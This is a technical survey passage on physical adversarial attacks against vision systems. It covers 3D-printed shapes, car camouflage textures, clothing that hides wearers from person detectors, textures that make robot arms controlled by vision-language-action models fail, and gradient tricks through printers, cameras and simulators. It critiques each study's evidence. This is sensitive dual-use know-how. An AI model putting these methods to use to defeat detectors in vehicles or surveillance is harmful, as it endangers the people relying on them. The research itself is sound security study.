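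The shape attack by Miao and colleagues avoids the problem of lighting because its target models classify point clouds instead of photographs. Earlier shape attacks often produced spikes or surfaces that passed through each other, which people notice and scanners cannot record correctly. Miao and colleagues therefore looked for nearly isometric deformations, which barely change the length of any line drawn on the surface. Such deformations can bend a surface, as when a sheet of paper is rolled into a tube, but cannot stretch it enough to pull out a spike.

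They penalise changes in Gaussian curvature, which at a vertex $v$ of a mesh is

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A}$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles of the triangles that meet at the vertex, and $A$ is the area around it. The angles of six equilateral triangles add up to 360 degrees, so the triangles lie flat and $K$ is zero. With five triangles the angles add up to only 300 degrees, so the surface rises to a point and $K$ is positive.

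Similar curvature alone does not guarantee similar lengths, although Miao and colleagues present a theorem that it does. Doubling the size of a flat sheet doubles every length but leaves its curvature at zero. Their attack also penalises long edges and unevenly spaced vertices, which helps to prevent such stretching.

Without random rotations, the attack succeeded on 98.45% of objects against PointNet, compared with 88.10% for the best earlier mesh attack, and changed the curvature far less. For the versions made to withstand rotation, the success rate after printing and rescanning was about two percentage points lower than in simulation for MaxOT and about four points lower for EOT. The printed objects were randomly selected from those in the simulated test, so part of these small differences could be due to chance.

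Size limits what an attacker can print. *OBJVanish* (2025), which designs shapes that laser scanners fail to detect, judged a human-sized print too difficult and expensive. Its physical version approximates the optimised shape with a stack of everyday objects, such as a backpack and an umbrella.

### Targeted objects that transfer

Changing texture and shape together can help an attack transfer. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a few photographs of an object to reconstruct it as a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. Their version stores features in a three-dimensional grid, and a small network turns them into colours.

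The attack converts the object's shape to a mesh and moves the vertices slightly. It alters their colours by changing the values in the grid and the weights of the small network, which affect many vertices at once, rather than by adjusting each vertex directly. The researchers tested 100 objects in 100 random views each, using gradients from the classifier ResNet-101. The last column shows the average over ten classifiers that the attack had not used.

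| What the attack changes | Success, ResNet-101 | Success, other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex colours and positions | 99.90% | 3.3% |
| Grid and network | 91.60% | 61.1% |
| Grid, network and vertex positions | 88.98% | 65.4% |

Adjusting every vertex colour separately fitted the attacked model almost perfectly but hardly transferred to other classifiers. Most of the improvement came from controlling colour indirectly. Moving the vertices added about four points on the other classifiers and subtracted nearly three on ResNet-101. Huang and colleagues found that shape changes alone hardly ever produced the chosen class if the object had to look natural.

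They printed 20 objects, half designed against the classifier ResNet-101 and half against DenseNet-121. They filmed each object in front of three backgrounds, walking around it with a phone, and tested 200 video frames for each object and background. The success rate ranged from 76% to 92% on the attacked model, depending on the model and background, and from 21% to 90% on the ten other classifiers.

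This is much broader evidence than the turtle and baseball provided, and the classifiers included two vision transformers. But the 200 frames of one object are far from independent, and ten objects per attacked model are still few. The optimisation used only white backgrounds, and success depended heavily on the background used in testing. For the objects designed against ResNet-101, success on the related ResNet-50 was 42% with one background and 85% with another.

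Vertex colours can be a good choice. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve transfer, because a mesh has far fewer vertices than a detailed texture has pixels, and the colours blend smoothly between vertices, which rules out the finest detail. The attack targets robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These robots see an object from changing angles as they reach for it, and the attack made them fail in up to 96.7% of attempts at a task.

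### Objects designed to be recognised

The same methods can make an object easier to recognise. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, consider designers who control both the model and the objects it sees, such as an engineer who can repaint a drone's landing pad. The designer minimises the loss for the correct class $y$ where an attacker would maximise it:

$$\delta_{unadv} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta; x + \delta, y)$$

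Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Delta$ for the permitted changes. The researchers optimised flat patches over random positions, sizes and rotations, and textures over random poses. A full renderer drew the textured objects, but the researchers computed the gradient from a simplified form of $Mx + b$ in which each pixel copies one texel. This form ignores lighting, so it gives a texel in deep shadow as much influence as one in full light.

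Patches covering 5% of an ImageNet picture raised accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. When the researchers degraded the pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects, patches of that size raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average, although the optimisation had included none of these effects.

For the physical test, they printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects, and photographed each object in 18 poses with and without its patch.

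| Object | Recognised without patch | Recognised with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

In total, the classifier recognised 27 of the 72 views without patches and 48 with them. None of the photographs included an unoptimised sticker, such as an ordinary picture of a racing car, so they do not show how much of the gain required optimisation. A patch of this kind also pushes the classifier towards one class whatever object it is attached to, so the racing-car patch could act as an adversarial patch on a different toy.

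Salman and colleagues tested their three-dimensional textures only in a simulator. They placed a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry in a virtual city and viewed each from 1,000 camera positions at five locations. The classifier recognised all four more often with the optimised textures, including in simulated bad weather. In a separate simulation, a drone landed more reliably on a pad with an optimised surface.

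## Differentiable renderers for textures and shapes

A differentiable renderer draws a 3D scene and computes the gradient of the image with respect to texture, shape or lighting. The 3D-printed turtle used a simple linear renderer for fixed shapes in simple lighting. Later attacks on cars, robots and clothing needed renderers that could handle reflections, realistic simulated scenes or a moving body.

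### From mesh to pixel

A typical renderer draws a textured mesh in four steps.

1. **Camera.** It multiplies each vertex by a matrix $C = PVM$. $M$ places the object in the scene, $V$ measures its position from the camera, and $P$ applies perspective.
2. **Visibility.** For each pixel, it finds the triangles that cover it and keeps the nearest.
3. **Texture lookup.** Each vertex stores a position in the texture image. The renderer interpolates between the positions stored at the triangle's three corners and reads the colour there, usually mixing the four nearest texels.
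4. **Shading.** It adjusts that colour for the light.

With $c$ for the texture's colour, $I_a$ for ambient light, $I_d$ for direct light, $n$ for the direction the surface faces and $l$ for the direction of the light, a simple shading rule is

$$I = c\,\big(I_a + I_d \max(0, n \cdot l)\big)$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.5, the ambient light is 0.4, the direct light is 0.6, and the surface tilts 60 degrees away from the light. The pixel's value is then 0.35, and raising $c$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.07. The picture varies smoothly with the texture. A change of shape or pose also affects the second step, where the pixel's colour can jump. As an edge crosses a pixel's centre, the pixel switches abruptly from background to object. Before and after the switch, the gradient with respect to the edge's position is zero.

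### Gradients across an edge

Soft rasterisation replaces the switch with a gradual change. If $d$ is the distance from the pixel's centre to the edge, positive inside the object, the renderer gives the object a share

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/w}}$$

of the pixel and the background the rest. The constant $w$ sets the width of the blur. Suppose the object's brightness is 0.9, the background's is 0.1, and the pixel's centre lies half a pixel outside the edge. An ordinary renderer gives 0.1 and no gradient. With $w = 0.5$, the soft renderer gives 0.32, and the brightness rises by 0.31 for each pixel the edge moves. With $w = 0.1$ the brightness is 0.105, almost correct, but the slope falls to 0.05. A wider blur gives more useful gradients and a less accurate picture.

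Physically based renderers trace rays of light and average many of them within each pixel. If an object of brightness 0.9 covers a share $s$ of a pixel and the background has brightness 0.1, the average brightness is $0.1 + 0.8s$, which changes smoothly as the object's edge moves. But each ray hits either the object or the background, and a tiny movement of the edge leaves nearly every ray's result unchanged. Averaging the rays' gradients with respect to the edge's position would therefore give zero, as it does for the step-function scores that EOT avoids. The renderer has to estimate the edge's contribution separately, for example by tracing extra rays along the edge.

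An attack that changes only the texture doesn't need any of this, because repainting an object doesn't change which surface appears at each pixel. As with the turtle, an ordinary renderer can find the texture coordinates, and only the colour lookup has to be differentiable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use soft rasterisation for vehicle textures and say it keeps the gradients stable. Since their attack never moves the mesh, the smooth texture lookup in the same renderer probably matters more than the softened edges.

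### Vehicle textures and the light on them

The first attacks on whole vehicles, in 2018 and 2020, were made without gradients from the renderer. One used a neural network trained to imitate the renderer, and another used a genetic algorithm to search for patterns. By 2022, an attack called FCA used a differentiable mesh renderer to optimise a texture covering a car's entire surface. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, credited FCA with bridging the gap between digital and physical attacks.

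Recent tests, which measure an attack by how much it lowers a detector's average precision, are less favourable to FCA. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested FCA in the driving simulator CARLA, where it lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 90.2% to 52.6%. A 2026 test by Lou and colleagues added darkness, fog and views from directly above, and FCA lowered average precision only from 52.5% to 49.8%. They argue that earlier renderers ignored or idealised the surrounding light and neglected the car's material. For example, glossy paint reflects the sky, which brightens both the dark and light parts of a pattern and reduces the contrast between them.

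*DTA* (2022) used a network to learn how a scene changes an object's colours. If a photorealistic simulator draws a spot on a car door with a brightness of 0.1 when the paint is black and 0.6 when it is white, a network that has learned the scene's effect can predict about 0.35 for mid-grey paint. Unlike the simulator, the network has gradients, so an attacker can optimise a pattern through it and still include shadows and reflections. The paper reports that DTA outperformed four earlier attacks in a photorealistic simulator, and it includes a real-world demonstration. In the 2025 test by Liang and colleagues, DTA's texture left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 54.5%, no better than FCA.

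A third approach starts from photographs of the real object and reconstructs it as 3D Gaussians. Ordinary Gaussians store colours that depend on the viewing direction, which mixes the paint with the light falling on it. During an attack, the optimiser can exploit this by making the same spot red from the left and blue from the right, which no printed sticker can do. Lou and colleagues found this problem in their own earlier attack. R-PGA, their 2026 method, gives each Gaussian a fixed base colour (its albedo), a surface direction, a roughness and a degree of metallic shine. The light that leaves a point in the direction $\omega_o$ is then

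$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface, and $f_r$ is the share that the material reflects towards the camera. The attack changes only the albedo while varying the light. It reconstructs only the car's materials, because reconstructing those of the whole scene failed. An image-translation network adjusts the background to match the new light.

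R-PGA also searches for hard conditions. It divides the possible viewpoints, distances and lighting into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After trying a bin, it updates the score with the current loss $L$, and it draws bins with probability $P_i$:

$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\, s_i + 0.5\, L, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Every score starts at 10, so the search tries most bins early on. Lou and colleagues show that this sampling follows the gradient of $\tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$, a smooth upper bound on the worst loss, and conclude that it guarantees uniform robustness. The equivalence is exact only when the scores match the current losses, and the bound is loose at their setting of $\tau = 1$. If each loss is one picture's detection confidence, which cannot exceed 1, the bound for 1,000 bins can be up to 6.9 above the worst loss. Once the scores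 settle, the hardest bin is at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the easiest. The method is therefore closer to an average weighted toward failures than to a worst-case search.

In CARLA, R-PGA lowered average precision across six detectors from 61.3% to 6.8%, compared with 13.3% for the best competing attack. It used gradients only from YOLOv3. It transferred less well to two large detectors with broader training, lowering DINO from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP from 93.9% to 67.5%. Average precision over the original six rose to 12.6% without the separation of paint from light, 10.7% without the matched backgrounds and 9.7% without the search for hard conditions. The more accurate simulation contributed more than the search, at least when the test images also came from a simulator.

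### Sparse and conflicting gradients

Even a correct renderer can give gradients that combine badly. Liang and colleagues identify two problems, the first of which depends on viewing distance. Suppose a car door is 200 texels wide and spans 100 pixels in a near view but 20 in a far one. If each pixel samples one texel, the near view updates 100 texels in each row and the far view only 20. The remaining texels receive no gradient, although they belong to the same patch of paint.

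Their remedy, nearest gradient calibration, gives each unsampled texel the gradient of the closest texel sampled in that view, if one lies within a set radius. When the radius was too large, gradients spread onto unrelated parts of the surface and weakened the attack. A renderer that averaged all the texels within a pixel, as a real camera does, would also give neighbouring texels gradients in the same direction. Part of the remedy's benefit may therefore come from correcting an unrealistic texture lookup.

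The second problem is that views from different angles can call for opposite changes to the same texels. The remedy sorts the views from the highest loss to the lowest, then removes from each gradient $g_i$ whatever overlaps with the ones before it:

$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp} \rVert^2}\, g_j^{\perp}$$

Suppose the update for the harder of two views changes two texels by (2, 0) and the update for the easier view changes them by (−1, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0.5). Removing the part of the second vector that lies along the first leaves (0, 1), so the average becomes (1, 0.5) and moves twice as far in the direction that helps the harder view. To a first approximation, the plain average would have left the easier view's result unchanged, while the new step makes it slightly worse. Views with similar updates also count together for little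 more than one view, so the combined update no longer follows the average that EOT maximises.

The table shows average precision in CARLA with each remedy. The attack used gradients from YOLOv3, so the results for Faster R-CNN measure transfer.

| Remedy | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.75% | 40.95% |
| Gradients spread to nearby texels | 3.45% | 18.33% |
| Overlap between views removed | 8.63% | 31.63% |
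| Both | 2.16% | 14.57% |

Most of the improvement came from filling in the sparse gradients. Together, the remedies made each step take about 23% longer. The attack was weakest from ground level, where YOLOv3's average precision was 12.5%, compared with at most 2.5% from higher angles. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the camouflage does not cover and which detectors recognise easily. They also printed the texture for a 1:24 model car, where it worked less well than in simulation, again mainly from low angles.

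### Joining gradients to a simulator

Realistic simulators model weather, traffic and moving objects, but most give no gradients. Researchers have therefore paired them with differentiable renderers that draw the same object from the same position.

Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, pair the game engine Unreal with the physically based renderer Mitsuba. Their software, UNDREAM, works in a loop:

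1. Unreal draws the scene with the current texture on the object.
2. The target model processes the pictures, and the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to their pixels.
3. Mitsuba, with a copy of the object and camera, carries that gradient back from the pixels to the texels.
4. The software updates the texture and loads it into Unreal.

With $U(T)$ for Unreal's picture of the texture $T$ and $R(T)$ for Mitsuba's, the gradient is approximately

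$$\nabla_T L \approx \left(\frac{\partial R(T)}{\partial T}\right)^{\top} \nabla_I L(I)\,\Big|_{I = U(T)}$$

The model always receives the realistic picture, but the gradient is accurate only if the two renderers' images line up. A small misalignment would assign a pixel's gradient to the wrong texel. The renderers use different axes and units, so the software converts every position and rotation between them.

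On the scenes supplied with the software, attacks with no limit on the texture reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. When changes were limited to 50 grey levels, accuracy was 33%. The lowest mean average precision for detection is 14.3% in the results table but 6.9% in the text. The study had no physical test and no control with a random texture, so it shows that the two programs can be used together but not how well the objects would work outside the simulator.

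Tex3D, the robot attack by Chen and colleagues, divides the picture instead. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, draws the robot, the table and everything else, while the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast draws the object under attack. With $m_t$ for a mask of the object's pixels at time $t$, the robot's model receives

$$O_t = m_t \odot x_t^{fg} + (1 - m_t) \odot x_t^{bg}$$

where $x_t^{fg}$ is nvdiffrast's drawing and $x_t^{bg}$ is MuJoCo's. Here the gradient matches the picture exactly, but the picture may differ from what MuJoCo alone would draw. At every step the system copies the object's pose, the camera and the lighting from one renderer to the other. With unaltered textures, the control model OpenVLA failed at most 1.2 percentage points more often on the combined pictures than on MuJoCo's own, so the join itself does little harm.

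A robot's task lasts hundreds of frames, and some matter more than others, so the attack gives more weight to frames in which the scene is changing quickly or abruptly. In one example, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. The table shows how often OpenVLA failed, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks.

| Condition | Task failures |
|---|---|
| Original texture | 24.1% |
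| Random noise on the texture | 31.1% |
| Attack without matched geometry | 65.8% |
| Attack without matched lighting | 76.8% |
| Attack with equal frame weights | 82.1% |
| Whole scene drawn in nvdiffrast | 84.6% |
| Full attack | 88.1% |

Matching the object's position mattered most, and matching the light mattered more than weighting the frames. Rendering only the object in nvdiffrast cut the time per step from about 25 seconds to 7. An attack on $\pi_{0.5}$, a newer control model, raised the model's failure rate from 2.8% to 69.3% when it used the model's own gradients, but textures optimised on OpenVLA made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail in only 28% to 37% of attempts.

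In the physical test, Chen and colleagues 3D-printed the objects and ran each task 100 times with a Franka robot arm and one camera. They also shifted the objects' positions. The robot failed in about 67% of attempts with the adversarial objects, compared with 41% to 51% for a flat patch and 50% to 57% for a patch optimised with EOT. They report no failure rate for the real robot with ordinary objects, so the share of these failures caused by the textures is unknown. The comparison with patches still suggests that a pattern covering the object is more robust to changes in the object's position.

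### Surfaces that bend

A rigid mesh suits a car, but clothing creases and moves with the body. The simplest cloth model is a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp of a flat image. The attacker marks control points $p_i$ on the pattern, moves them by random amounts, and finds the warp that carries every point to its new place with the least bending:

$$f(x) = a + Bx + \sum_i w_i\, \phi(\lVert x - p_i \rVert), \qquad \phi(r) = r^2 \log r$$

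The terms $a$ and $B$ shift, rotate and stretch the whole pattern, and the weights $w_i$ add local bends. Each EOT draw uses a new set of movements. Xu and colleagues modelled their moving T-shirt this way.

A thin-plate spline warps the pattern but does not model the body beneath it, so it can't represent an arm crossing the chest or a raised knee hiding the cloth behind it. Zhang and colleagues combined the warp with a 3D mesh of a person, which accounts for cloth that turns away from the camera. However, they tested their clothes on two people turning in circles, which varies the viewpoint much more than the pose.

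*UV-ATTACK* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) uses a neural body model, a network that draws a particular person in any pose. Such networks usually store the clothing's colours in their weights, which makes the clothes slow to change. This one predicts, for each pixel, a body part and a position on that part's texture. The program then looks up the colour in an ordinary image, so the gradient can reach that image without passing through the body model.

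New poses are random draws from a statistical model fitted to poses from a video of the person and from a public collection. Each step of the attack also draws a camera position, lighting and a background, then warps the texture with a thin-plate spline. This is EOT with the pose included in the transformation distribution. A diffusion model generates the pattern, and the attack adjusts the model's starting noise.

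They tested the clothes on 1,000 new poses, with Fast R-CNN as the target model. They counted a detection if the detector's box and the true outline shared at least a tenth of their combined area.

| Attack | Poses used in optimisation | Success on new poses |
|---|---|---|
| Voronoi camouflage from 2023 | One fixed pose | 25.5% |
| Diffusion pattern | One fixed pose | 25.4% |
| Diffusion pattern | Frames from a video | 82.5% |
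| Diffusion pattern | Random draws | 85.8% |

When the test did not vary the poses, the Voronoi camouflage succeeded 97.2% of the time and UV-Attack 98.4%. Nearly all of UV-Attack's advantage therefore came from varying the pose, and a video of the person supplied most of the variation needed. The random draws had a small advantage in this test because the test poses came from the same statistical model as the draws.

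Li and colleagues also printed the pattern on long-sleeved tops and trousers. The clothes hid the wearer from Fast R-CNN in 82% of frames in one physical test and in 92% to 98% of frames in another, which was filmed at three indoor locations and at three times of day outdoors. Covering the arms and legs was important, since success in digital tests fell from 84% to 23% when the pattern covered only the upper body.

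### Photorealism and physical strength

The argument for better renderers is that a more realistic simulation produces a more effective adversarial object in the physical world. Lou and colleagues tested this most broadly, printing textures from R-PGA and five other attacks as stickers for a 1:24 model car and taking about 1,200 photographs of each. The other attacks include ACTIVE, a 2023 successor to DTA that projects the pattern onto the car from three directions. GRAC (2025) models how light interacts with the surface, and RAUCA-E2E (2025) learns the effects of weather and light. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision.

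| Texture | Simulation | Model car, strong light | Normal light | Low light | Model car, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 52.5% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| DTA | 34.6% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| GRAC | 15.2% | 61.4% | 45.0% | 81.6% | 62.7% |
| Gradient calibration | 12.1% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
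| R-PGA | 2.3% | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% | 28.4% |

R-PGA, which models light and material in the most detail, had the strongest result in every column. ACTIVE ranked only fifth in simulation but came second on the model car, 4.4 points behind R-PGA. DTA and ACTIVE come from the same group and both use photorealistic rendering, yet their results on the model car differ by 50 points, so something other than photorealism must explain much of the gap.

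The results for different lighting are also mixed. The rendering equations of Liang and colleagues do not include lighting. Their texture did about as well as ACTIVE and RAUCA-E2E in normal light and much worse in strong or low light, as we would expect if more realistic rendering makes textures more robust. But GRAC does model light, and it failed just as badly in low light.

Lou and colleagues took the photographs from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a real car, and from 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal. They took none from the low angles at which another driver would see the car, where such attacks are weakest. They also did not print the versions of R-PGA with parts removed, so they measured the benefit of separating paint from light only in simulation.

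Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the renderer's effect by rerunning older attacks with their own renderer, which models direct and reflected light. The older attacks improved in simulation but remained weaker than the new one. Part of the remaining gap came from the new attack's loss function. Removing the term that disrupts the detectors' internal features lowered success by 13 to 19 points with the renderer unchanged. On a 1:18 model car, the full attack succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, about ten points less than in simulation. They attribute the drop mainly to mismatches between the simulated scenes and the photographed locations.

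Some physical effect is possible without a 3D model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits photographs of vehicles and uses the lightness of the original picture as a rough approximation of shading. It reports that the camouflage transfers to the physical world, but acknowledges that the method does not model geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint. A direct test of whether photorealism helps would print two textures optimised with the same loss, target model and number of steps but different renderers, and photograph both under the same conditions.

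## Putting the real printer, camera or simulator in the loop

Colour charts, blur models and renderers each imitate only part of the imaging chain. An attacker can instead pass the pattern through the real chain during optimisation and measure the result. Researchers have done this by training a network on photographs of printed pages, by computing each step's gradient from a real photograph, and by projecting the pattern onto an object and adjusting it there.

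A perturbation's strength in a digital file is a poor guide to its strength on paper, so the printed version has to be measured. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 perturbed images made with six types of attack. Under an attack that limited the change to each pixel, one classifier's accuracy was 0% on the files and 100% on the scans. An attack that limited the sum of all changes was weaker on the files (50% accuracy) but stronger on the scans (70.8%). Perturbations that printing preserved more faithfully were not more successful. A network cleaned the scans before classification, so printing may not account for all of the attacks' loss of strength.

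### Learned imitations of printing and photographing

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed 200 ImageNet images, photographed them, and trained two networks to turn a digital image into a simulated photograph of its printout. Pix2pix learns from aligned pairs, while CycleGAN needs no alignment because it learns to translate in both directions and to recover the original after translating an image and then translating it back. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* treats this technique as a supplement to EOT for effects that EOT's transformations do not cover.

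The attack starts from the simulated photograph $p(x)$. EOT then computes a perturbation $\delta$ under random scaling, rotation and shifts, and the attacker prints $p(x) + \delta$. The gradient never passes through the simulation $p$. The idea is that printing removes most detail the first time, so an image that has already lost that detail will change less when printed. Jan and colleagues tested this by printing and photographing 30 images four times. Similarity to the original (SSIM) fell from 1.00 to 0.69 in the first round and then to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. Mean squared error supports the idea less clearly, since it grew about as much in the third round as in the second.

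They then attacked Inception v3 on 102 other images, limiting the perturbation to 30 grey levels and targeting the least likely class. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target class for photographs taken from straight ahead.

| Attack | Success in photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 0% |
| Method of Eykholt and colleagues | 55% |
| EOT | 78% |
| EOT, starting from a real photograph | 84% |
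| EOT, starting from CycleGAN's simulated photograph | 85% |
| EOT, starting from pix2pix's simulated photograph | 91% |

Real photographs worked no better than simulated ones, so the simulation's accuracy does not explain the gain. Jan and colleagues suggest that the networks' distortions remove features of the original class, making the image easier to attack. Ordinary blur might do the same, but they did not test it. The comparison also favours their method, because the budget limits only the distance from the simulated photograph, so the total change from the clean image can be larger.

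The attack also worked with devices not used for training, succeeding 90% of the time with another phone and 97% with another printer. EOT alone also improved on the second printer, to 91%, so that printer's higher resolution probably helped both methods. At 45 degrees off centre, the success rates were 62% with pix2pix and 33% with EOT alone.

*Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) puts an imitation of printing and scanning inside the EOT loop, so the gradient passes through it. The target was a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document, an unusually hard case because reprinting the altered image restores the traces that the attack tried to remove. With the imitation, one attack's success on 20 reprinted documents rose from 25% to 70%, and another's from 20% to 65%. But the limit on the perturbation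 also rose, from 0.15 to 0.4 of the full colour range, and the mean squared change to the image grew about fivefold. In a second test, on a detector, success rose from 11 of 19 images to 14, with the limit tripled. Neither test separates the effect of the imitation from that of a stronger perturbation.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator, which gets an attack's gradients past JPEG's rounding, also works for a whole imaging chain. Let $d$ be everything that happens between the file $x'$ and the cropped photograph $z = d(x')$, and let $f$ be the target model and $L$ the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is

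$$\nabla_{x'} L\big(f(d(x'))\big) = J_d^{\top} \, \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z = d(x')}$$

where $J_d$ records how much each pixel of the photograph changes when each pixel of the file changes. Nobody can differentiate a printer and a camera to obtain $J_d$, so the straight-through estimator replaces it with the identity:

$$\nabla_{x'} L\big(f(d(x'))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z = d(x')}$$

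The attacker photographs the printout, computes the gradient for the photograph, and applies it to the matching pixels of the file. In software, the model's input becomes

$$x' + \mathrm{sg}\big[d(x') - x'\big]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant. The expression equals the real photograph, but its derivative with respect to $x'$ is 1.

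In the earlier example of a grey printer, a file value of 0.5 prints as 0.45, and the printed value rises by 0.7 for each unit of increase in the file value. If the model's gradient at 0.45 is 2, the true gradient with respect to the file value is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The estimator gives 2, which has the correct sign but is too large.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues had used this estimator against defences that process an image before classifying it. They also generalised it by allowing any differentiable approximation in place of the identity, but only for computing gradients. Using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another, which supports running the real process in the forward pass.

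### Six images and 113 printouts

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to printed pages, using a setup modelled on the 2016 experiment by Kurakin and colleagues. They printed six ImageNet images on each page with a Canon colour laser printer, photographed the page with a hand-held iPhone 13 Pro, and gave the cropped images to the classifier ResNet-50. Each 12-step iterative attack needed 13 printouts, including one of its random starting point. The experiment ran iterative and one-step attacks at four budgets, with and without the estimator, and used 113 printouts in total, including one clean page.

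The table shows how many of the six images the classifier still labelled correctly. When the images were clean, it labelled five correctly, both as files and in the photograph.

| Attack | Budget, grey levels | File, ordinary attack | File, with estimator | Photograph, ordinary attack | Photograph, with estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
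| | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Iterative | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| | 16 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

At a budget of 4, the ordinary iterative attack left three images correctly classified in the photograph, and the version with the estimator left none. On the digital files, the ordinary attack left none correctly classified and the version with the estimator left three. Someone who compared the attacks only on the files would have chosen the one that was less effective in the photograph.

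A budget of 4 is very small for a physical attack, but all the results come from the same six images. The attacks were untargeted, so a closely related wrong class counted as a success. Each printout was photographed once, always from roughly the same position, and the experiments did not include an EOT attack with the same budget for comparison.

### The sign of the substitute gradient

Xu and colleagues argue that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the sign of the substitute gradient is "always accurate". They call the method optimal for attacks that use only the sign. The argument holds if each pixel in the photograph depends only on the matching pixel in the file and brightens with it, but several ordinary distortions break that condition.

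Clipping is the mildest case. If a file value is so high that raising it no longer changes the printed colour, the true gradient is zero and would leave the value where it is. The estimator still gives a direction. A step up has no effect on the print, while a step down can bring the value back into the range where it affects the colour.

Sharpening in the camera can give the estimated gradient the wrong sign at some pixels. Suppose the camera doubles each pixel and subtracts half of each neighbour, and the model's gradient for three adjacent pixels of the photograph is (4, 1, 4). The estimator brightens all three. But brightening the middle one also darkens its neighbours in the photograph, so its true gradient is $2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 4 = -2$. The true gradient for each outer pixel is 7.5. Brightening all three by $e$ still raises the objective by $13e$, compared with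 $17e$ if the middle pixel is darkened instead.

A misaligned crop can do much more harm. Suppose the crop in the four-pixel model with weights (3, −1, 3, −1) is off by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front. The true gradient for the file is then (−1, 3, −1, 3), so the estimator gets every sign wrong and its step lowers the score by $8e$. Broad patterns are affected less, because neighbouring pixels usually need the same change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment breaks their assumption, and white edges in their published crops show that misalignment occurred.

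When a colour is outside the printer's gamut, changing one channel in the file can change the others in print. Suppose a printer can produce only colours whose red and green values add up to at most 1, and replaces any other colour with the nearest one it can print. A file colour of (0.9, 0.7) then prints as (0.6, 0.4). If the model's gradient is (3, 1), the estimator raises both channels equally, and the printed colour does not change. The true gradient is (1, −1), so the attacker should raise red and lower green.

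The estimator's sign is therefore sometimes wrong, but a small step still helps as long as its correct changes outweigh its wrong ones. The next photograph then lets the attacker compute a new gradient at the colours that actually appeared. Athalye and colleagues claim only that such gradients are slightly inaccurate and often need more steps, but still lead to an adversarial example.

### A driving simulator in the loop

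A simulator can take the place of the printer and camera. Xu and colleagues used CARLA, whose renderer gives no gradients, to place a rectangular patch in 20 driving scenes. A patch fills only part of the frame, so the identity no longer matches its pixels to those of the picture. They replaced it with a perspective warp $r$, which puts the flat patch in the right position but ignores light, weather and surroundings. With $c$ for CARLA's picture, the model's input is

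$$r(x') + \mathrm{sg}\big[c(x') - r(x')\big]$$

The target detector, Faster R-CNN, looked for vehicles and pedestrians. For the limited attacks, the starting patch was a picture of city art.

| Patch | Budget, grey levels | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.81% |
| Unaltered city art | – | 43.29% |
| Optimised through the simulator | 2 | 33.20% |
| | 4 | 17.12% |
| | 8 | 4.22% |
| | No limit | 0% |
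| Optimised outside the simulator | No limit | 38.73% |

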